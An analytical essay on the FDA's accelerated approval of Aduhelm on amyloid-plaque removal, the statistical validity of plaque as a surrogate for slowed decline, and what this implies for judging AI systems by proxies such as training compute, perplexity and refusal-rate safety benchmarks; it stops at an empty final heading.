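# The Aduhelm approval and what it teaches about regulating AI by proxy tests

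## How did the FDA come to approve Aduhelm on plaque removal?

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody drug for Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 7 June 2021 because it clears the brain of amyloid plaque, which consists of clumps of the protein amyloid beta. Biogen had not shown to the agency's usual standard that the drug slows the loss of memory and daily function. Anyone drafting approval rules for AI faces a similar problem. A regulator cannot observe a model's harms before its release, so it has to judge the model by something it can measure, such as a test score or the computing power used to train it.

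### Endpoints and the legal test

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to judge a treatment. A clinical endpoint is one that matters to patients in itself, such as a slower loss of memory and independence in Alzheimer's disease. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use instead because they expect it to predict a clinical endpoint. Plaque on a brain scan is a surrogate. Patients cannot feel it, and removing it is worthwhile only if their lives go better as a result.

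For most drugs, the FDA wants clinical evidence. Its *Draft Questions* (2020), which it wrote for its outside advisers on Aduhelm, give the usual standard as "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which generally means two adequate and well-controlled trials. One large trial can be enough if it is about as convincing as two smaller ones.

Accelerated approval is a separate route for serious diseases, in which the FDA judges a drug by its effect on a surrogate and expects it to offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments (Medical Xpress, 2021). On the day of the approval, Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, set out the legal test in a memo to the chair of the advisory committee, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). Dunn wrote that a company must provide substantial evidence that its drug changes the surrogate, and that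 the change must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

That test is strict about the drug's effect on the surrogate, and aducanumab easily met that standard. It is looser about whether the surrogate predicts a benefit to patients, which only has to be "reasonably likely". Nearly all the doubt about Aduhelm concerned this second requirement.

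### Two trials, two answers

*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results of the trials behind the application. Most of its authors worked for Biogen during the research. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had identical designs and began within about a month of each other in 2015. They enrolled people aged 50 to 85 with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, all with amyloid visible on a scan. Each patient received a low dose, high dose or placebo by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

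The main outcome was the change in patients' scores on the CDR-SB, a scale of dementia severity, after 78 weeks. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* describes how a clinician scores the scale after interviewing the patient and someone who knows the patient. The clinician rates six areas, including memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), for a total of 0 to 18. Biogen's statisticians planned to enroll enough patients to detect a half-point difference, about a quarter of the decline they expected on placebo.

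The protocol also included a futility analysis, a check partway through on whether a trial is still worth running. Statisticians use the data so far to calculate the probability that the finished trial will show a significant benefit. If that probability is very low, the sponsor can stop the trial and spare patients an ineffective drug. Biogen planned to stop if the probability fell below 20% for every dose in both trials. The analysis used data from the roughly half of patients who had enrolled early enough to finish by late December 2018. The probabilities fell below 20%, an independent monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen halted both trials on 21 March 2019.

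That calculation pooled data from EMERGE and ENGAGE to predict the remaining results, on the mistaken assumption that the twin trials would behave alike. Their results already differed in the interim data. Patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. When Budd Haeberlein and colleagues redid the calculation using only each trial's own data, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, so the trials would have continued under Biogen's own rule.

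Patients had also gone on attending visits between December and the halt, so the final data set held 65% more observations than the interim one. In October 2019, as *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies* recounts, Biogen announced that on the larger data set EMERGE had met its main goal after all. ENGAGE had not. The figures for the high dose were these:

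| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial (all groups) | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| CDR-SB difference from placebo | −0.39 (22% less decline) | +0.03 (2% more decline) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Scanned patients below a proposed cut-off for amyloid after 78 weeks | 48% | 31% |

The EMERGE result can't fairly be called data-dredging. Biogen's researchers collected the data under blinded conditions before the halt was announced, and they applied the main analysis they had planned from the start, excluding only data that came in after the announcement. But the ENGAGE data were collected and analyzed the same way. Either the drug works and ENGAGE missed the effect by chance, or it doesn't work and EMERGE's positive result was due to chance. The trials' matching designs give no reason to believe one over the other.

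A drug that slowed decline by a tenth or a quarter of a point could also have produced both results, because the two confidence intervals overlap between about −0.26 and −0.09. A rough pooling of the two published estimates, which was not the planned analysis of either trial, gives a difference of about −0.18 with an interval from −0.39 to +0.03. This suggests a benefit but doesn't rule out no effect. Even the favourable result, from EMERGE, was modest. The placebo group worsened by 1.74 points on average and the high-dose group by 1.35.

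Biogen attributed the split to dose. Partway through the trials, it had raised the high-dose target from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram for carriers of ApoE ε4, a gene variant that about two-thirds of the participants had. ENGAGE had enrolled faster, so the change affected fewer of its patients. Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure*, a report from a December 2019 conference, describes the company's case. Among patients who enrolled after the change, those on the high dose declined 30% more slowly than the placebo group in EMERGE and 27% more slowly in ENGAGE.

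This is a reasonable hypothesis, and a third trial could have tested it. The evidence for it is weak because Biogen picked out the subgroup after seeing the results. In the summary memorandum that accompanied the approval, the FDA (2021) called lower exposure "a small but contributing factor" and admitted that such analyses could not remove the doubt ENGAGE had created. According to the same memorandum, the agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, pointed to a different possible cause: placebo patients seem to have declined faster after the dose change, which could have made the drug look better in EMERGE than it was.

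The high dose sharply reduced plaque in both trials, though by about a sixth less in ENGAGE. So the drug removed a good deal of amyloid from the brains of ENGAGE patients, but they still declined as fast as people on placebo.

### What the advisers voted on

On 6 November 2020 the FDA took the application to its Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose votes do not bind the agency. FDA staff told the panel that the evidence for the drug "appears strong", according to Being Patient, a news site about dementia. But Massie told the panel he saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, according to RAPS, the outlet of a professional society for regulatory staff.

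Eleven panel members voted on four questions. The first was whether Study 302 (the FDA's name for EMERGE) gave strong evidence of effectiveness when "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301" (ENGAGE). One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The two-trial standard explains this framing. Because one trial had succeeded and the other had failed, the application needed EMERGE to count as the single persuasive trial that the rules allow. That required the panel to set ENGAGE aside, which it declined to do. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports the panel's worry that the positive data from EMERGE "could be a mirage".

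Most members also rejected Study 103, a small early study, as supporting evidence, with seven against, four uncertain and none in favour. The last and main question was whether it was "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness", given the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the drug's measured effects on the biology of the disease. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

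The panel voted on clinical evidence but never on whether plaque removal could justify accelerated approval. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report on an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA never put the matter to the panel even for discussion. Dunn wrote that the accelerated route was "not directly discussed" at the meeting, given its focus on clinical benefit. *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question*, in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, goes further and reports that the FDA "expressly disavowed the pathway" there. Both can be true, since an official can rule a subject out without opening it for debate. If Pink Sheet is right, though, the advisers left the surrogate question alone because the FDA had told them it was not under consideration.

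The closest the FDA's advisers came to this question was a vote on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the disease's underlying biology, including amyloid, the protein tau and signs of nerve damage. Five said yes, none said no and six were uncertain. Even a unanimous yes would have established only that the drug acts on the disease process, not whether this makes patients better off, which is the deciding legal question.

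Press reports that the panel voted against approval therefore need careful reading. The panel rejected the case for ordinary approval but had given no opinion on the case the FDA eventually relied on.

### The change of route

The FDA reviewed Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months. The House committees traced the change of plan to 7 April 2021, when an internal council of FDA experts gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. On 28 April the agency told Biogen that it would consider the drug for accelerated approval instead. It approved the drug on 7 June without consulting its advisers again. According to the law note *Ignoring the Experts* (2022), the agency had not previously indicated that it would accept amyloid as a surrogate for these trials.

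Dunn said the panel's discussion of the conflicting trials had led officials to reconsider accelerated approval, a route meant for drugs with "residual uncertainty" about their benefit. Oddly, the doubt that ENGAGE created became part of the argument for this route, though under ordinary approval it was a reason to refuse the drug or ask for another trial.

Regulators normally use a surrogate because it can be measured years before the clinical outcome, but Aduhelm's trials had already measured the clinical outcome in more than 3,000 people. The FDA noted that companies often ask to switch to a biomarker after a trial fails, and that rescuing a failed study through accelerated approval is "typically inappropriate". It said Aduhelm was an exception because amyloid is a defining feature of Alzheimer's disease and EMERGE had shown a benefit, whereas in the usual rescue attempt the biomarker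 is poorly understood and the clinical data show no sign of benefit. The agency also cited the lack of any treatment that slows the disease, and patients' stated wish for a drug that was likely to work even if some doubt remained.

The point about EMERGE has some merit. Most failed drugs don't have even one positive trial, and the test as Dunn stated it doesn't rule out using a surrogate when clinical results exist. But the FDA also counted EMERGE as evidence that plaque removal predicts benefit, after its own advisers had refused to accept the trial as evidence that the drug works. Without EMERGE, the agency had only the biology, a small early study and the record of other amyloid drugs. Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA* reports that seven members of the advisory committee later wrote that the FDA had given no persuasive scientific basis for the surrogate.

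### Resignations, a wide label and an unfinished trial

Three members of the committee resigned within days. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" in a letter to the head of the FDA. The neurologist David Knopman did not want to be "part of a sham process", Drug Discovery and Development reports. He had recused himself from the November vote because he had worked on the aducanumab trials, so he cannot have been objecting that the agency overrode his own vote. Joel Perlmutter, also a neurologist, gave the narrowest reason, that the FDA had approved the drug "without further discussion with our advisory committee". The agency had changed the question without asking its advisers the new one. Perlmutter's complaint is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if the FDA was right about amyloid.

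The first label was also disputed because it cleared Aduhelm "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", with no limit on stage, although both trials had enrolled only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The House committees found that the FDA had recommended the broad wording. Biogen staff worried that the company would lose credibility by going beyond its evidence, but internal papers recorded "NO plan to push back". A surrogate makes it easy to extend an approval beyond the patients studied. People with advanced Alzheimer's disease also have plaque, so an argument that removing plaque helps patients can be applied to them too.

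The risks were no better known in those later stages. In the trials, 35% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling on their scans, compared with 3% on placebo, though most had no symptoms. In July 2021, after a month of criticism, the FDA narrowed the label to the stages Biogen had studied.

That left the confirmatory trial, on which accelerated approval depends. The FDA required a randomised, controlled trial long enough to show changes in patients. It gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish and until February 2030 to report, so the drug could have been on sale for more than eight years before anyone knew whether it worked. EMERGE and ENGAGE had taken about three years to enrol their patients and needed another year and a half to treat the last of them.

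Biogen ran ENVISION, which *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease* lists as a phase 3b/4 study, to meet the requirement, but never completed it. Sales of Aduhelm had been tiny, Medicare had declined to pay for it outside approved studies, and Biogen gave the drug up in 2024. That January, the company announced that trial participants could keep getting the drug until 1 May and that commercial supply would end on 1 November. ENVISION had more than five years left before its deadline, and the conflict between the EMERGE and ENGAGE results is still unresolved.

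## Was plaque removal a sound stand-in for slower decline?

Biogen gave up aducanumab before its confirmatory trial could show whether clearing plaque helps patients. Other companies kept testing the same idea with other antibodies, and their results partly support the FDA's 2021 decision to rely on plaque. Drugs that clear a lot of plaque tend to slow decline a little, but the amount cleared is a poor guide to how much any one drug will help.

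### What makes a surrogate valid

A marker can track a disease closely and still be a bad surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria that require more than correlation. The treatment must affect both the marker and the outcome, the marker must predict the outcome, and the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient received, the last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). For Alzheimer's, this means that once a doctor knows a patient's plaque level, knowing whether the patient had the drug or the placebo should not improve the forecast of decline. Plaque fails this condition if a drug also helps or harms patients in ways that don't involve plaque.

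The standard warning against relying on surrogates came from heart medicine at about the same time. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared such drugs with placebo, and it randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo. The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but the drugs also caused deaths in a way that counting extra beats could not reveal. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) lists both drugs among the early failures of approval by surrogate. Biogen funded the review, and many of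 its authors work or used to work there.

Few surrogates meet Prentice's full condition, so researchers usually look for two weaker kinds of evidence. The first is patient-level correlation, meaning that the people who lost the most plaque also declined the slowest. Chen and colleagues report such a correlation among treated patients in EMERGE, though across antibodies these correlations are mostly modest. *Aging modulates amyloid clearance kinetics during anti-amyloid therapy*, which followed patients taking the antibody lecanemab in ordinary practice, found no significant correlation between plaque removed and cognitive change. Neither result is strong evidence, because patients who clear plaque well may differ from the others to begin with. In trials of another antibody, gantenerumab, patients whose plaque fell below a cut-off declined more slowly, but they had also been at an earlier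 stage of the disease.

Testing for trial-level association means comparing whole treatment groups to see whether the drugs and doses that remove more plaque than placebo also slow decline more than placebo. Randomisation makes each comparison with placebo fair. The FDA needs this kind of evidence because it has to decide what will happen if people take a drug instead of going without it, and a correlation among people who all took the drug can't show that. Even Chen and colleagues call trial-level correlation necessary but not sufficient, since the drugs differ in more than the plaque they remove.

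### The evidence in June 2021

The FDA's case for amyloid started with biological evidence that some families carry mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's disease. Early trials were also encouraging. In PRIME, the small aducanumab study that the advisory committee had not accepted as support, higher doses removed more plaque, and patients on the highest dose declined less over a year. Mid-stage trials of lecanemab in 2018 and donanemab in March 2021 also found both less plaque and slower decline.

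Many amyloid drugs had failed, which counted against the idea that removing plaque slows decline. But this evidence was weaker than it might seem, because several of the drugs removed too little plaque to show that removing it is useless. Researchers often measure plaque as a standardised uptake value ratio (SUVR), which compares the scan signal in areas where plaque gathers with the signal in a reference area. The older antibodies bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab lowered this ratio by 0.1 or less, while the best newer drugs lowered it by 0.2 to 0.3.

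The trial-level evidence in favour was thin, though. Across five dose groups in lecanemab's mid-stage trial, the correlation between plaque removed and benefit was 0.80, but with only five points, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.10). Biogen's researchers made a similar comparison across aducanumab trials and found that more plaque removal went with more benefit. According to Chen and colleagues, that comparison included PRIME, EMERGE and ENGAGE's low-dose group but left out ENGAGE's high-dose group, which contradicted the pattern.

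The best evidence on the other side appeared in the *BMJ* less than four months before the approval. In *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials*, Ackley, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021) used public research money to pool 14 trials, and declared no industry ties. Their method treats random assignment as an "instrument", something that changes plaque but does not depend on a patient's health. In essence, it divides a drug's effect on cognition by its effect on plaque to estimate how much cognition changes for each unit of plaque removed.

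Removing plaque had almost no effect on cognition. Lowering plaque by 0.1 SUVR units improved scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test, by 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.1. A drug that removes plaque as well as lecanemab does would raise a patient's score by about 0.1 points, or 0.37 at the upper end of that interval. By comparison, carrying the ApoE ε4 gene variant lowers scores by roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points a year.

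This was a serious but fragile warning. Ackley and colleagues could get data for only 14 of 34 eligible trials, some of which had hardly changed plaque, and the MMSE is not very sensitive in early disease. They also had to assume that the drugs affect cognition only through amyloid. They calculated that one more large and very successful trial would have made the pooled effect significant. A later team, largely from Biogen, corrected some of the inputs, added newer trials and found a significant effect.

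When the FDA approved aducanumab, nobody had shown across trials that treatment effects on plaque went with treatment effects on cognition, and the one broad attempt, which Ackley's team had just published, had failed to find a link. Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the case slightly when they write, in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, that no evidence on the question existed at the time.

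### What the later antibodies did

Lecanemab's was the first large trial to clearly support the idea that removing plaque slows decline. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease* (Papaliagkas, 2025) reports plaque levels in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without amyloid and 100 the average for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had 59 centiloids less plaque than patients on placebo and had declined 0.45 points less on the CDR-SB. Donanemab removed 88 centiloids and slowed decline by 0.67 points in patients with low or medium levels of tau, the other protein that builds up in the disease.

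*Gantenerumab Does Not Slow Clinical Decline in Early Alzheimer Disease* describes two trials, GRADUATE I and II, with almost 1,000 patients each. The drug reduced plaque by 66 centiloids in one and 56 in the other, about as much as lecanemab, but showed no significant clinical benefit in either trial.

Lecanemab's results can be used to estimate how far this departs from what plaque removal would predict. Its benefit of 0.45 points for 59.1 centiloids of plaque removed comes to about 0.0076 points per centiloid. If plaque removal accounts for the whole benefit, and every centiloid counts the same, that rate should roughly predict the other results. The gantenerumab intervals below come from 2 Minute Medicine (2023).

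| Trial | Plaque removed, compared with placebo (centiloids) | Predicted benefit (CDR-SB points) | Observed benefit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 59.1 | sets the rate | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.67) |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 88 | 0.67 | 0.67 (0.40 to 0.95) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 66.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 56.5 | 0.43 | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.55) |

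Donanemab's benefit matched the prediction exactly, which must be partly luck because its interval is wide. Gantenerumab's benefit was about 60% of the predicted value in one trial and less than half in the other. Chance could explain both shortfalls, since each interval includes the predicted value. Roughly pooling the two trials gives a benefit of 0.25 points with an interval from about 0 to 0.50, which is barely compatible with either no effect or the predicted 0.47. Chen and colleagues, however, report that the pooled gantenerumab data reached significance.

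The trials also differ in ways that make them harder to compare. GRADUATE ran for 116 weeks (about 27 months) and CLARITY AD for 18 months, so if the benefit grows with time, gantenerumab fell further short than the table suggests. But if gantenerumab cleared plaque more slowly than lecanemab, its patients had less time to benefit from the removal. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* also takes its plaque figure from a substudy of 698 people and its clinical figure from the full trial of 1,795.

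Chen and colleagues count gantenerumab's failure as support for plaque as a surrogate, because its plaque removal and clinical effect were in line with those of earlier drugs. That is hard to reconcile with GRADUATE I, in which gantenerumab removed more plaque than lecanemab had and seemed to help less. A better defence of the surrogate is that the amount of plaque left behind matters more than the amount removed. Knopman (2023), the neurologist who had resigned from the FDA's committee over aducanumab, writes in *Lecanemab reduces brain amyloid-β and delays cognitive worsening* that lecanemab cleared amyloid in two-thirds of patients. Only 28% and 27% of patients on gantenerumab reached an amyloid-negative scan in its two trials. Aducanumab fits the pattern too, since a larger share of patients fell below a proposed plaque cut-off in EMERGE than in ENGAGE.

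However, researchers proposed such thresholds after seeing which trials had succeeded, and the trials used different cut-offs. Chen and colleagues themselves advise against sorting trials this way, because whether a trial counts as a success depends partly on its size. If the threshold idea is right, it somewhat weakens the case for the 2021 decision, because the FDA accepted a reduction in plaque as its surrogate without requiring patients to reach any particular level.

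### Pooling the trials

Two recent syntheses seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether plaque removal predicts slower decline. Ren and colleagues gathered 39 comparisons between a drug and placebo from 23 trials of seven antibodies, and fitted a line relating each drug's effect on plaque to its effect on the CDR-SB. If plaque were a perfect surrogate, the line would have a clear slope and every comparison would fall on it. It would also pass through zero, meaning that a drug that didn't change plaque would bring no benefit.

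Their line passes near zero, and its slope of 1.41 (95% credible interval 0.60 to 2.21) implies that lowering plaque by 0.3 SUVR units slows decline by about 0.4 points. The scatter around the line has a variance of 0.02, which is a standard deviation of 0.14 points, almost a third of lecanemab's effect. A drug with a predicted benefit of 0.4 points could therefore plausibly slow decline by anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 points, even if the line is exactly right.

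For single drugs the link is much less certain. Ren and colleagues estimated a slope of 5.57 from the aducanumab trials alone, with an interval from −0.82 to 11.82, which is compatible with no relationship. The interval narrows to between 0.05 and 5.69 when the model also uses data from the other antibodies, but this assumes that the drugs behave somewhat alike, which is one of the things in doubt. Even with the added data, the slopes for donanemab, gantenerumab and the three older antibodies could be zero.

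The link is also weaker on other scales. Ren and colleagues found no clear relationship for the MMSE. For the ADAS-Cog, a test of memory and thinking, they report no meaningful association in the abstract but describe a real slope with a lot of scatter in the body of the paper. Fewer trials reported these scales, so the weaker results may partly reflect a lack of data. One of the eleven authors works for Roche, which developed gantenerumab.

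The second synthesis is a Cochrane review by Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026), *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*. It pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. Drug companies had funded every trial, while Italian public bodies funded the review. At 18 months, the average effect was 0.12 standard deviations on the CDR-SB and 0.11 on the ADAS-Cog. The CDR-SB effect is a bit over a quarter of a point if scores vary as much as they did in the lecanemab trial. Nonino and colleagues called both effects trivial, found at best a small gain in daily functioning, and concluded that removing amyloid "does not seem to be associated with clinically meaningful effects". The harms included brain swelling on scans in 119 of every 1,000 treated patients, against 12 on placebo, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Are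 medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*.

Other researchers objected to the Cochrane review within days. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that 15 of the review's 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market. The neuroscientist Bart De Strooper said mixing these with the successful drugs "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". The article does not list the critics' industry ties.

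The critics are right that the average is weak evidence about lecanemab or donanemab, and it is even weaker evidence about plaque removal as a surrogate. Testing whether benefit rises with plaque removal requires drugs that removed little plaque as well as drugs that removed a lot, so the failed antibodies belong in an analysis like Ren's. But a simple average of the same trials obscures any such relationship, so it can't support the claim that removing amyloid brings no meaningful benefit.

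The effect is still small when the drugs that barely cleared plaque are excluded. In *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, Vamanu, Mastaleru and colleagues (2026) pooled only lecanemab, donanemab, aducanumab and gantenerumab and found 0.42 points less decline on the CDR-SB. That may be an overestimate, since a rough pooling of the main published results for the same drugs gives about 0.35. Vamanu and colleagues put the effect near the lower limit of what patients would notice, and it varied widely between drugs. According to Applied Clinical Trials, Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, put the benefits in individual trials at around 2% of the tests' range.

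So the two syntheses can both be roughly right about the data, because more plaque removal goes with more benefit on the CDR-SB, but the benefit is still small. Ackley changed position accordingly. In *Estimated effects of amyloid reduction on cognitive change*, Ackley, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked how people with different prior beliefs should respond to the lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab trials. They concluded that rational observers with a wide range of prior beliefs should now accept that there is a small benefit.

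Nobody has yet run a good version of the test closest to Prentice's idea, which would estimate how much of a drug's effect comes from removing plaque. Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025), in *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal*, tried it with data on 815 participants in a solanezumab trial. They estimated that plaque removal accounted for 23% of the drug's effect, but the interval, from −125% to 253%, was too wide to be informative. Solanezumab had removed too little plaque to test the idea. The same analysis of a drug that works would be far more informative, but researchers outside the companies have had little access to the patient-level data it requires.

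### Did later drugs vindicate the decision?

Defenders of the approval have a better case now than they did in 2021. The law required only that plaque removal be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Two antibodies that clear plaque have since slowed decline in large trials, and a leading sceptic of the link now accepts a small effect. The FDA's general claim about amyloid has turned out partly right.

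But the FDA approved aducanumab, and the lecanemab trial produced no new data on that drug, whose own two large trials had conflicting results. If removing plaque reliably slowed decline, the benefit seen in EMERGE would be more credible, but the gantenerumab trials showed that the link is unreliable. The size of the benefit also matters, because a real benefit can still be too small to justify brain swelling in about a third of patients.

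The later approvals also relied less on plaque than their timing suggests. According to the milestones listed by Chen and colleagues, lecanemab received accelerated approval based on plaque removal in January 2023, four months after its makers announced a positive result on the CDR-SB in a large trial. Full approval followed in July, based on that trial. Donanemab's full approval in 2024 was also based on clinical results. If the surrogate had been wrong, the FDA would have found out from those trials before many people had taken either drug.

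It is fairest to judge the 2021 decision by what officials knew at the time. They had supportive genetics, promising early trials, a pooled analysis that found almost no effect, and two large trials of aducanumab with conflicting results. An official could reasonably have concluded that the drug probably helped a little, and the "reasonably likely" standard may not require more. But the same evidence showed that only another trial could settle whether the drug worked. Lecanemab's later success strengthens the case that amyloid was worth targeting, but it doesn't justify selling aducanumab for years before results from that further trial were due.

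## Do AI safety tests predict harm any better than plaque predicted decline?

AI safety tests probably don't predict harm any better than plaque predicted decline, and for most of them nobody can tell. To assess plaque, Ren and colleagues drew on 39 comparisons between a drug and placebo. The equivalent for AI would be data on a few dozen models or safeguards, showing how much each one changed a test score and how much it changed real harm. AI researchers don't have that data. They have evidence about single steps between a measurement and a harm, and several of those steps look weak.

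### Training compute

The simplest proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use it to screen for models that need scrutiny. When Anthropic backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. Falling below such a threshold doesn't show that a model is safe, but if no other rule applies, nobody has to check, so in practice the model is treated much as if it were safe.

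In December 2026 Anthropic gave regulators a reason to doubt that threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put the training compute of most Claude models released that year below 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish also said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, takes the statement as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. But the statement covers only most of the models, and a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest may still exceed 10²⁶.

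Compute is linked to harm only through capability, and developers keep getting more capability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold becomes more lenient every year. Plaque measurements don't have this problem, because a centiloid meant the same in 2026 as in 2021. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would catch more of the capable models and also more of the harmless ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The same article associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, more than ten times what Anthropic reports for most of its own. Either Anthropic trains unusually efficiently, as it believes, or outsiders are misjudging a figure that most developers keep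 secret.

### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would register such gains in efficiency. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and researchers average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

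L is the model's loss, and its perplexity is e^L, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures and argued on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They did not set the first limit or say who would check compliance in their essay.

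Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, pointing out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss measures only the first of two training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149.

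These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic ran the index under varying conditions. Still, they show the kind of failure that Prentice's criteria for surrogates rule out. Even when a model's loss is known, knowing how much reinforcement learning it had improves the forecast of what it can do. OpenAI's own figures suggest the same. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between must have come from elsewhere.

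Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company that reached an agreed limit on loss could stop pretraining there and put its effort into reinforcement learning. Its models would keep improving while it complied, and Kaplan says the extra reinforcement learning could create safety problems of its own. Pachocki's proposal is less vulnerable to this than it sounds, since it would base limits on loss together with other measurements, but preventing such gaming would then depend heavily on those other measurements.

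Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to predict harm. A model that can explain how to attack a power grid leads to damage only if it provides the explanation, someone uses it, and the attack succeeds.

### Safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks measure something closer to harm than plaque was to decline, because they test behaviour. A typical one sends a model a fixed list of dangerous requests and counts how many it refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that researchers had already defined, with triggers chosen in advance. Just two look for dangers that nobody had foreseen. The review also found that 166 (79%) reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass rate, so a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas can count equally as failures. Only 36 distinguish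 degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

In the criticism most relevant to Aduhelm, Yu and colleagues write that developers treat refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes, although halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. Their partial remedy is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of real conversations, so the model would produce self-harm content about once in 90,000 requests and hateful content about once in 15,000. That is a sixfold difference, though the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points.

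That number is better than the refusal rate, but it only estimates how often a model writes something bad, and nobody has measured how many people that writing hurts.

### What 520 clean answers prove

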